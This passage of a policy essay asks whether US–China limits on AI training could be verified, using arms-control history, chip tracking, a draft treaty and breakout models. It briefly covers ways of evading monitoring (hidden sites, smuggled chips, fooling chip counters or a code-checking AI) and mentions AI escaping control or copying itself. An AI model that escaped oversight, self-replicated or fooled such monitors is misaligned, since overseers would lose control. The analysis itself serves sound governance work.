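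The final treaty provided for inspections of declared sites, including some at short notice, and for observers to watch the destruction of missiles. Each side could also monitor the exits of one production plant on the other's territory. American officials knew these measures would not catch everything. The chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, wrote that the more certain a country wanted to be about the other side, the more of its own secrets it had to expose. He and his colleagues settled for checks that would make serious cheating risky. The inspections worked well enough for both sides to complete them in 2001, though the treaty collapsed in 2019.

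This is Coe and Vaynman's best evidence, because the inspections changed and the objections shrank. In November 1987, after the two sides had settled the limits on missiles, their senior officials were still arguing about verification, including which American sites to exclude. But Coe and Vaynman divide the negotiations into two rounds too neatly. Several of the sources they cite for American alarm about "anytime, anywhere" inspections date from 1987, so much of the rethinking happened late in the second round. The first round broke down partly because Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles began arriving in Western Europe. Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, also wanted a deal more than his predecessors had.

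Vaynman's book attributes the same treaty to each government's uncertainty about the other's politics. The two accounts are compatible if uncertainty made negotiation seem worthwhile and redesigned inspections made the treaty safe enough to sign. It would be hard to say which mattered more.

### How far the cases support the theory

Coe and Vaynman chose cases from different periods, with different weapons and kinds of government, to see how widely their theory applies. The cases show that officials often worried about exposing secrets and sometimes turned down deals because of it, but they don't show how often the trade-off prevents an agreement. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But that figure covers those arms races as a whole, and the share caused by the trade-off could be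 much smaller.

A theory like this can also become circular, because any failure to reach a deal can be taken as proof that the trade-off was severe. Evidence of what officials thought before the outcome was known guards against this, but its quality varies. The British cabinet papers and the CIA study are good evidence. Records of Soviet deliberations for most of the Cold War remain largely closed, so researchers have to infer Soviet fears mainly from public statements, memoirs and American reports. Governments that accuse inspectors of spying may also be making excuses.

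Other scholars blame domestic politics, particularly American hawks who would never accept a treaty with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks and doves mostly disagreed about how likely and how dangerous cheating would be. If inspections exposed no secrets, both governments could have adopted whatever checks the most suspicious hawk demanded. This argument accounts for hawks who worry about cheating, but not for someone like Trachtenberg, who thinks the rivals want incompatible things.

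Coe and Vaynman also answer that objection. A government that wants superiority should still prefer a settlement that gives it what an arms race would have won, without the expense of racing. Such a settlement always exists in their model because the prize can be divided in any proportion, which is rarely true in real disputes. The United States and China could not easily agree on who would win an AI race, and even if they could, the loser would be unlikely to give up in advance what it expected to lose. This may be the theory's weakest point, and it means that solving the inspection problem would remove only one of several obstacles.

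Coe and Vaynman suggest a few ways to ease the trade-off. A neutral body could inspect a country and report only whether it was complying. Both sides would have to believe that the body was honest and free of spies, a condition UNSCOM failed to meet. Rivals with open societies should also find it easier to check on each other without inspectors.

Better technology can help by letting satellites do more of the monitoring, but in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman warns that a tool which collects more information for checking a treaty may also collect more for planning an attack. CargoScan helped because its designers limited what it could see. An AI agreement that relied on inspections would need tools with similar limits, which could confirm what a data centre was doing without copying the model inside it.

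## Whether limits on AI could be checked

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't photograph a trained AI model, which is a computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and a copy meant for a hospital looks the same as one meant for an army. Fatalists conclude that no inspector could confirm that a rival was keeping an AI agreement.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why limits on AI would be harder to check than those in earlier arms treaties. Inspectors under those treaties measured physical things, such as neutrons from a missile's warheads, and trained experts could check the measurements independently. No instrument can show in advance that an AI system will do something harmful. Researchers are learning to interpret the insides of neural networks, but they can't yet produce evidence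 that all experts would accept.

This is a strong objection to any treaty that requires inspectors to judge what a model might do. Most proposals are meant to avoid it by limiting the computers used to train models.

### Dual use and the "dead zone"

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have managed to limit many weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) looked at two properties of a technology to try to explain why dual use ruins some agreements and not others.

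Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on how much the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, production and deployment, and on how quickly one can become the other. When distinguishability is low, a state needs more monitoring to catch cheating.

Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. When integration is high, an inspector checking one thing also learns about many others, which worsens the transparency–security trade-off.

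| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | States watch from outside or restrict inspections, as with warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Inspections must be intrusive, but states can tolerate them, as with nuclear plants | The "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, and satellites after 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies into these categories. Some moved between categories over time, which gave 29 episodes to study. Five episodes fell in the dead zone, and only one of those produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has always had serious verification problems.

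Soviet missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets between the early 1960s and 1971. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites, so the inspections Washington wanted for its 1964 missile freeze had to cover both. By 1971 the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in silos and launching larger, visibly different rockets into space, and American analysts could easily separate the two. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for SALT I, but the satellites improved over the same years, so it is hard to know how much each change contributed to the agreement.

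In the 1960s observers could usually tell what a satellite was for, but this had become harder by the late 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American uses of space.

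The anti-satellite talks are Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence, because the same governments signed SALT II in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987. General hostility can't explain why they agreed on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons. But the Reagan administration had another reason to refuse an anti-satellite agreement, since it was planning missile defences in space.

Nuclear technology shows that states can solve half of the problem, which is telling civilian use from military use. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also make material for a bomb, so only inspectors can tell what it is doing. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West German reactors. They did not mention any wider military danger, and West Germany eventually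 accepted inspections.

### Does AI belong there?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI from the outside, and the difference will lie in code that neither side wants to show. AI is also spreading into so many weapons and products that inspecting one system could reveal something about many others. They conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges."

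This may not settle the matter. The dataset covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but leaves out components and enabling technologies such as microprocessors. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology, so their conclusion about it extends the theory to a kind of case they did not test. Five episodes in the dead zone are also a small sample.

A more important question is whether inspectors could tell military AI from civilian AI. A limit on the size of training runs would cover both, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for, only how to tell a large training run from a data centre's other work. But both countries would also lose the civilian benefits of bigger models. This would be less drastic than a ban on all motor vehicles would have been between the world wars, because existing models could keep running, but it would still hurt companies whose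 business depends on the next model.

Chips are also much easier to find than software. This makes violations easier to detect, but inspections could still expose secrets, since banks, laboratories and intelligence agencies all use chips. In Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, a limit on very large training runs might belong in the same category as limits on warships, which rivals could watch from outside, while a limit on small experiments would stay in the dead zone.

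Vaynman and Volpe suggest getting around the problem by limiting how AI is used. But the victim of a violation could respond only after the damage is done. A government might accept that for a hacking campaign, but responding afterward makes little sense when an AI system has already escaped control.

### What inspectors could count

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three reasons to regulate compute instead of data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect large training runs because the runs need buildings and a lot of power. Governments can deny people chips. Compute also comes in units that inspectors can count.

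Researchers usually measure a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They measure the size of a data centre by comparing its computing speed with that of the H100, an Nvidia chip. A data centre as fast as a thousand H100s has 1,000 H100-equivalents, whichever chips it contains.

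One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, and three firms make the special memory they need. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record most new AI chips as they are made.

Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. But tracing a chip to its owner doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the chips, though it was not trying to find smaller sites.

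The next table lists what an outsider could see, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, alongside calculations from the draft agreement discussed below. The last column shows how long a site would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit on new training runs.

| H100-equivalents | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large building with its own power lines | About 3 hours |
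| 10,000 | Cooling equipment too big for the building, and a constant 10-megawatt load | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 4 months |
| 16 | Almost nothing | 2 years |

Satellites are good at detecting the largest sites in the table but poor at detecting those below 10,000 H100-equivalents, and even a site with 1,000 could pass the limit in less than two weeks. The 10,000 figure is uncertain because it comes mainly from one open-source study, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better with secret methods, but a government trying to hide a site would make their job harder. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

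Satellite pictures are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). Electricity use doesn't reliably identify them either, since cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw constant power. Both can help a government decide where to look, but someone still has to go inside to confirm what a site is used for.

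### A draft agreement, step by step

The most detailed proposal so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence until it can be made safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek-V3 used, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Existing models could keep running, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

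Washington and Beijing would be the first two members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either government could veto its decisions. Each would also run its own checks, using its own spies and satellites as well as everything the technical body learned. The process would go roughly like this:

1. **Declaration.** Within 120 days, each country lists every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with the location, type and number of the chips. It updates the list at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.
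2. **Consolidation.** Owners keep their chips but must house them in declared sites that inspectors can reach. Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they can't monitor stops making AI chips.
3. **Approval.** A developer planning a medium-sized run shows the technical body its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts.
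4. **Monitoring.** Inspectors, cameras and power measurements check what the chips are doing. The technical body can also rerun a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. If it still can't tell, the chips must be switched off.
5. **Challenge.** A country that suspects a hidden site asks for an inspection. If the Council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year.
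6. **Response.** A country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Council can then order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows states to sabotage or attack the hardware.

A serious flaw in the challenge procedure is that China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own territory, because the Council starts with two members and works by consensus. Each could also block a finding of guilt against itself. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection (though nobody has ever requested one). A veto would at least look suspicious, and the other government would still have its own intelligence. But the inspections would work best against smaller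 countries, which are not the ones Washington and Beijing worry about most.

The paper says small clusters will be difficult to find. Sites with 10,000 chips should be fairly easy to find, it says, but 1,000 is uncertain, and the search may become quite difficult below 100. It sets the limit at 16 partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce. It also acknowledges that neither government is currently willing to sign such a treaty, and suggests building up to it through declarations and shared warnings of large training runs.

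### Why research is harder to check

A limit on training compute works only while dangerous models need a lot of it, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount they need. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that needed 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. Satellites can find a site with 10,000 chips but probably not one with 370. Some advances are also sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

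The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), by the draft's lead author, examines how such a ban could be checked. It cites a finding that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations in two leading models with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

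Two things make the problem less hopeless. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger clusters to find out which are worth using. Also, Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, few enough for intelligence agencies to follow many of them and for inspectors to interview them.

The second advantage may not last. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. The 2025 draft agreement was based on the assumption that existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter. If they are now, inspectors would also have to monitor what models do after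 training, which a limit on training runs does not cover.

Emily Otto and Xue Lan came close to endorsing the same rule, that AI should not improve itself without human involvement. This may be one of the easier limits to agree on, but it is among the hardest to check, because an inspector would have to know how much of the thinking behind a lab's research came from its models.

Scher lists 28 possible measures. Eight deal with secret projects, twelve with known AI organisations, five with the use of declared chips, and three with keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find a secret project. Governments could also pay informants. An American programme for reporting financial fraud has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But informing on a secret state project is much more dangerous than informing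 on a bank. The danger is probably greater in China than in the United States, so Beijing might learn more from such a scheme than Washington would.

Scher favours checking known labs with an AI that reads a company's code and reports only whether it breaks the rules. Inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had fooled the AI. They could also review every training run on a monitored cluster for unfamiliar methods. A secret research group might invent a better algorithm undetected, but it would risk exposure by using it on the large computers that inspectors were watching.

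That still leaves secret data centres, which Scher calls the most difficult challenge. Inspectors can't review code on a computer they don't know about.

### Which tools exist

Ansari rated 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI or enforce limits on it. The table adds Scher and Thiergart's rating of satellites and Scher's view of the methods that rely on people.

| Readiness | Tools |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Satellites, on-site inspections, power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records, interviews, whistleblower channels |
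| Close to ready | Chip registers, and software that estimates where a chip is from how quickly it answers a signal |
| Years of research needed | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches |
| Only an idea | Training runs that cannot start until several governments approve them electronically |

The tools a treaty needs most are the least developed. Software can recognise AI training in a data centre with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and the chip's owner might be able to tamper with them.

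Ansari doesn't think the tools have to be perfect. Nuclear inspectors use seals that a determined person could break, because a broken seal is evidence of tampering. A chip that reliably showed signs of tampering would be useful for the same reason, as long as inspectors checked it.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites. Inspectors who can't work out what a data centre is doing can still confirm that it is switched off. This needs no new technology, but it leaves the chips idle, and companies would press for something better. Their optimism is about engineering, and they did not study how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

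Checks can be combined, so no single one has to catch every violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Others use separate devices that watch the chips from outside, so inspectors would not have to trust the chips. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of finding a secret site, at least one would succeed about 78% of the time. In practice they would not be fully independent, since a government that hides a building well will probably choose its staff carefully too.

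### What each method would reveal

Unilateral monitoring is the easiest kind for a suspicious government to accept, but the methods that can reveal what is happening inside a data centre require the other side's help.

| Method | Whose help it needs | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Nobody's | Little that a rival can't see already |
| Spying | Nobody's | The spy's own sources, if the government has to show its evidence |
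| Aircraft and electricity records | The host government and power companies | Other industrial and military sites |
| Chip registers | The host government and chip owners | Where the armed forces and intelligence agencies keep their computers |
| Inspectors in data centres | The host government and the operator | Training methods, customers' data and security arrangements |
| Interviews | The host government and researchers | Trade secrets, and which researchers are worth recruiting |

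A register of chips would be sensitive even if it contained nothing about models, because a rival could use it to choose targets for sabotage. Inspections would also worry both sides. American companies would fear losing the methods that keep them ahead, especially since Washington already accuses Chinese labs of copying their models. Beijing would not want American officials to learn how well its own chips work or where it got the foreign ones.

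Scher and colleagues propose ways to protect sensitive information during inspections. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away, and the technical body would log who looked at what. Military and intelligence data centres could have fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks, but they are also where a government would be most likely to run a secret project. The nuclear deal with Iran involved a similar compromise over military bases.

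Better technology might ease the trade-off. Some chips can run a job in a sealed environment and prove facts about it, such as how much computing it used, without showing the code. Ansari reported in April 2026 that this did not yet work across many chips at once, which a frontier training run would require. Another suggestion is for the two countries to check each other's records on a neutral computer that both trust, though they would have to agree on who builds it.

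### Smuggled chips, Chinese chips and scattered chips

Sceptics also point out that many chips are already missing from anyone's records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even an honest Chinese government might struggle to find them all, and Washington would have trouble telling honest failure from cheating. Sales records, amnesties and payments to owners would help recover some. AI chips usually stay useful for only a few years, so if inspectors tracked every new chip, the hidden stock would slowly become less useful, though it could be large enough to matter until then.

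China is also building its own chip industry, which weakens any plan that depends on TSMC and a few Western suppliers. A treaty could put inspectors in Chinese factories too. An advanced chip factory would be very hard to build and hide at present, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to stay true for some years. But American export controls have given Beijing a strong reason to keep its progress secret, so it might resist inspections of chip factories even more than inspections of data centres.

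Distributed training is a newer problem. Developers used to need thousands of chips in one place, connected by very fast cables. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. If the method works for much larger models, inspectors can't rely on finding a single large data center.

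Those models are still small by frontier standards, and spreading chips out does not reduce the number a developer needs. A register that follows each chip from the factory would work wherever the chips ended up. The draft agreement also counts chips as one cluster if they work together, and it bans research into training methods that would escape monitoring. Distributed training therefore weakens satellite surveillance much more than chip tracking. But it makes unregistered chips more dangerous, because their owners would not have to bring them together.

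All of these replies depend on starting early. Ansari cites an estimate that secure monitoring chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common. By then, chip production may have spread to more countries and dangerous models may need far fewer chips. The two governments could begin the work without a treaty. Washington already wants to know where the chips it restricts end up, so it has a use for chips that report their location.

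## Whether there is time to answer cheating

Detecting a violation is of little use if the violator has already won, and fatalists think AI moves fast enough to make this likely.

Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection alone won't deter a cheater who expects to come out ahead anyway, which can happen if the other side has no time to react. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance past an agreed limit. The response window is the time a state has to act after a rival's breakout begins and before the rival's advantage becomes decisive.

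Navies between the world wars had a long time to respond to cheating because battleships took years to build. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, the practical bottleneck in Britain's 1936–37 programme was making heavy guns. HMS King George V, begun at the start of 1937, entered service near the end of 1940. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders stayed calm when Japan abandoned the naval limits in 1936 because they were sure they could win any arms race that followed.

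A country leaving the Washington Naval Treaty had to give two years' notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a long slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

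In the scenario, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit, then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, they pause development and use those systems to work on alignment. They resume development in 2040. The pause comes six years later than Kimmel's summary of the plan suggests.

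The group expects some cheating. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor, says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo described a test case in which China hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. The plan puts the chance of anything like this at 5–20%.

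### How long a secret project would need

The economic model in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* offers a test for Plan A and similar agreements. In the model, a follower is six months behind a leader. Both are in or near a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would complete takeoff in 18 months.

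The follower advances partly through its own research, which depends on its compute and the quality of its models, and partly through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. But if the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so it slows down and needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

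If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the relationship is

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. A follower that gets four-fifths of its progress from diffusion has a u of 4, so catching up takes it about twice as long as the lead. If it gets almost nothing from diffusion, catching up takes about as long as the lead.

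If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that began in month 24 would have 16 times as much compute as one that began on the first day. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart, which the main example sets at zero.

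### What the two countries would pay to watch each other

The less time countries have to answer cheating, the more closely they must monitor each other, which costs more. In Gan's example, a country scores 3.2 if it breaks the pause and the other doesn't respond, 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but a country that discovers cheating in time can start racing again and cut the cheater's score from 3.2 to 1.

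If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average and stops being attractive when p reaches about 32%. Monitoring discovers cheating at random, at an average rate of m times per month, so the chance of at least one discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). That chance reaches 32% when m = 0.383/w.

Each country pays 27m for monitoring. It gains 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will not pay more than that. The agreement therefore works only if

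27 × 0.383/w ≤ 1.5, or w ≥ 6.89 months.

Gan calls 6.89 months the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time drops below the critical window at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but its burden on each country would outweigh the agreement's benefits. The date depends heavily on the assumptions.

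| Change to the example | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with checks | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The rivals are equals, and a breakout must gain a year's progress to be decisive | 12.4 |

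Joint safety research makes the pause itself less dangerous, which makes cooperation worth more and cheating less tempting. The two countries can therefore accept a shorter window. The 31.8 months falls near the end of the example's 36-month pause. After that point, the leader's scheduled restart would come before a secret project could catch up.

### What these dates depend on

Gan offers the dates as an illustration, not a forecast. The 18-month takeoff, the 12-month catch-up time and the 75% chance of catastrophe in an unrestrained takeoff all come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan chose the cost of monitoring and the value each country puts on winning, and says no evidence guides the second choice.

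Gan calculates the 18.9 months from milder risks (10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race), not directly from the 75% figure. With the full simulation's more extreme risks, 80% for a race and 2.3% for a three-year pause, the leader would at first rather fall behind than rejoin the race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after some safety research, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If an unrestrained takeoff carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, cooperation is worth too little to governments to justify paying for monitoring, and the agreement lasts 0.1 months.

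The example also leaves out false alarms and the security risk of openness. Coe and Vaynman consider that risk the main obstacle to arms control. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Including the harm from exposed secrets would raise the cost of monitoring, and a rise of about 74% is enough to stop the agreement from starting.

A 32% chance of catching a breakout in time would not reassure many defence ministries, since the other 68% of breakouts would succeed. Even at the start of the pause, the most that both countries would be willing to pay would give them only a 49% chance of timely detection. Gan's agreement deters cheating by making it a poor gamble, but a government that considered losing the race a national disaster would want a much higher chance of detecting a breakout in time.

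The follower in the example is also weaker than China appears to be. Its own research matches what 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, while The Economist put China's compute at one-seventh of America's, or about 14%. If Chinese labs used their compute as efficiently as American labs do and devoted the same share of it to research, China would fall between two of Gan's other cases, in which the agreement lasts 2.5 months and 8 months.

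Gan may overstate the danger of cheating by treating a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day still loses if the leader waits out the full 36 months, because the leader restarts with far more compute and finishes first, in month 39.6. The follower benefits from the breakout only if it can use its temporary lead, perhaps by attacking the leader's data centres.

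### Would Plan A run out of time?

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, far longer than any agreement in Gan's example. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the two countries were a year from superintelligence in 2029 and the deal collapsed in 2033, the extra compute built by then might put them only a month away. The plan therefore calls for new data centres that the rival could destroy if the agreement broke down, so that both sides would return to roughly the compute they had before the deal.

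Its other protection is fast detection. AI developers would publish the logs of their research data centres in real time for rivals and the public to read. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly audits, which would give a lab a month to cheat after each visit. In Gan's example, monitoring that is barely enough to deter cheating at the start would take 31 months on average to discover it. The group expects monitoring hardware to add 0.1–1% to the cost of a data centre. If public logs could reveal cheating within days at that cost, the growth of compute would matter much less.

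Gan and the AI Futures Project also consider different kinds of cheating. Gan's follower secretly runs its whole normal research programme, while the cheater in Plan A has only the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed. That helps explain why Gan's follower needs a year and Plan A's cheater needs more than a decade. But the 1.5% figure is optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips are untraceable, which would be about 5% of the 20.2 million worldwide.

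Plan A also gives up the lead, which in Gan's model gives its owner time to respond. It would publish research and let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier, so that no single project could dominate. In the same model, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout if the rivals are equal and any lead is decisive. Plan A depends on transparency to make up for the lost lead.

Kokotajlo also answers fatalists who say that AI moves too fast for any agreement. He argues that if a hidden project with a few chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the big labs could get there in a few months with the chips they already have. Very fast progress would make both cheating and an open race more dangerous. This is a good reason to want an agreement, though it doesn't make one easier to enforce.

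### How fast AI is moving

The research group METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) found that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. It has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours for the best public models. At that rate, the tasks models can complete would become almost four times longer during Gan's critical window of 6.89 months.

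Task length is a better guide to how soon the takeoff might begin than to how much time there would be to answer cheating. METR is measuring companies with enormous data centres, and a secret project would probably move more slowly. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, just before the governments in his scenario reach their agreement.

A second measure is how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty relied on an estimate of threefold a year, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as 60-fold. At the 60-fold rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 170 in one year and three in two years. Inspectors might cope with the slower rate for some time, but at the faster rate they would soon have to look for individual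 computers.

### What delay would take away

Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to later. *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could stop them and rates how easily each could be reversed.

| How reversible | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | States refuse inspections; nobody is willing to enforce the rules; AI companies gain political influence; labs find ways to fool chip monitoring |
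| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to track; chip production spreads; training works across scattered sites; research bans fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes, for example through war |
| Almost impossible | Algorithms improve; a new method needs far less compute; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, publishes it, or releases one that can run and copy itself |

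The reversible obstacles are mostly political and the nearly irreversible ones are all technical, so a government that waits for better relations with its rival may have little left that it can control by the time relations improve.

Training a dangerous model would be especially hard to undo. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no known method could prove to a rival that every copy had been deleted. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few can run it, so inspectors would then have to watch every small cluster able to do so. Nobody knows in advance which model will be dangerous, so Barnett recommends acting before there is a clear signal.

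This argument doesn't require an immediate pause. Barnett wants governments to track chips, develop monitoring tools, require AI companies to report what their models can do, and exchange information with rivals. These steps cost relatively little and would be useful even if governments later chose a milder policy. The exception is the proposal to use export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep chip production concentrated. This would make inspections easier, but Beijing would see it as containment.

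### Acting early or waiting

Governments also have reasons to wait. A pause would delay medical and economic benefits, and nobody has shown that superintelligence would be catastrophic. Semafor reports that critics who want faster progress dismissed Plan A because they reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. A government that shares their view will not give up much for monitoring, as Gan's 25% case shows. If clearer evidence of danger emerges, the two countries might accept a stronger agreement than either would today.

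A pause can also come too early. Agreements tend to break down, and *Introducing Plan A* cites the expiry of New START in 2026 and the short life of the Iran nuclear deal as reasons to use an agreement well while it lasts. In Gan's simulation, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, a leader pausing alone does best to wait until month 14.8.

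These arguments mostly support delaying a pause, not delaying the preparations for one, which take time whether or not the danger is clear. *Introducing Plan A* puts the development time for data-centre monitoring equipment at one to two years, and Scher and colleagues allow two to five years for monitoring built into chips, though weaker methods could be ready within months. A government that began work on such chips at the end of 2028, when Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated, would have them between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

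## Terms that unequal rivals can accept

Even if the United States and China could watch each other closely and had time to respond to cheating, they would still have to agree on what to limit. Almost any limit would help one of them more than the other. The United States is ahead in AI and fears giving up its lead, while China fears that a deal would keep it permanently behind.

### Who gains more

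Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that insecure states ask who will gain more from cooperation, because a rival may later use its larger share against them. Joseph Grieco put the idea into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

U = V − k(W − V)

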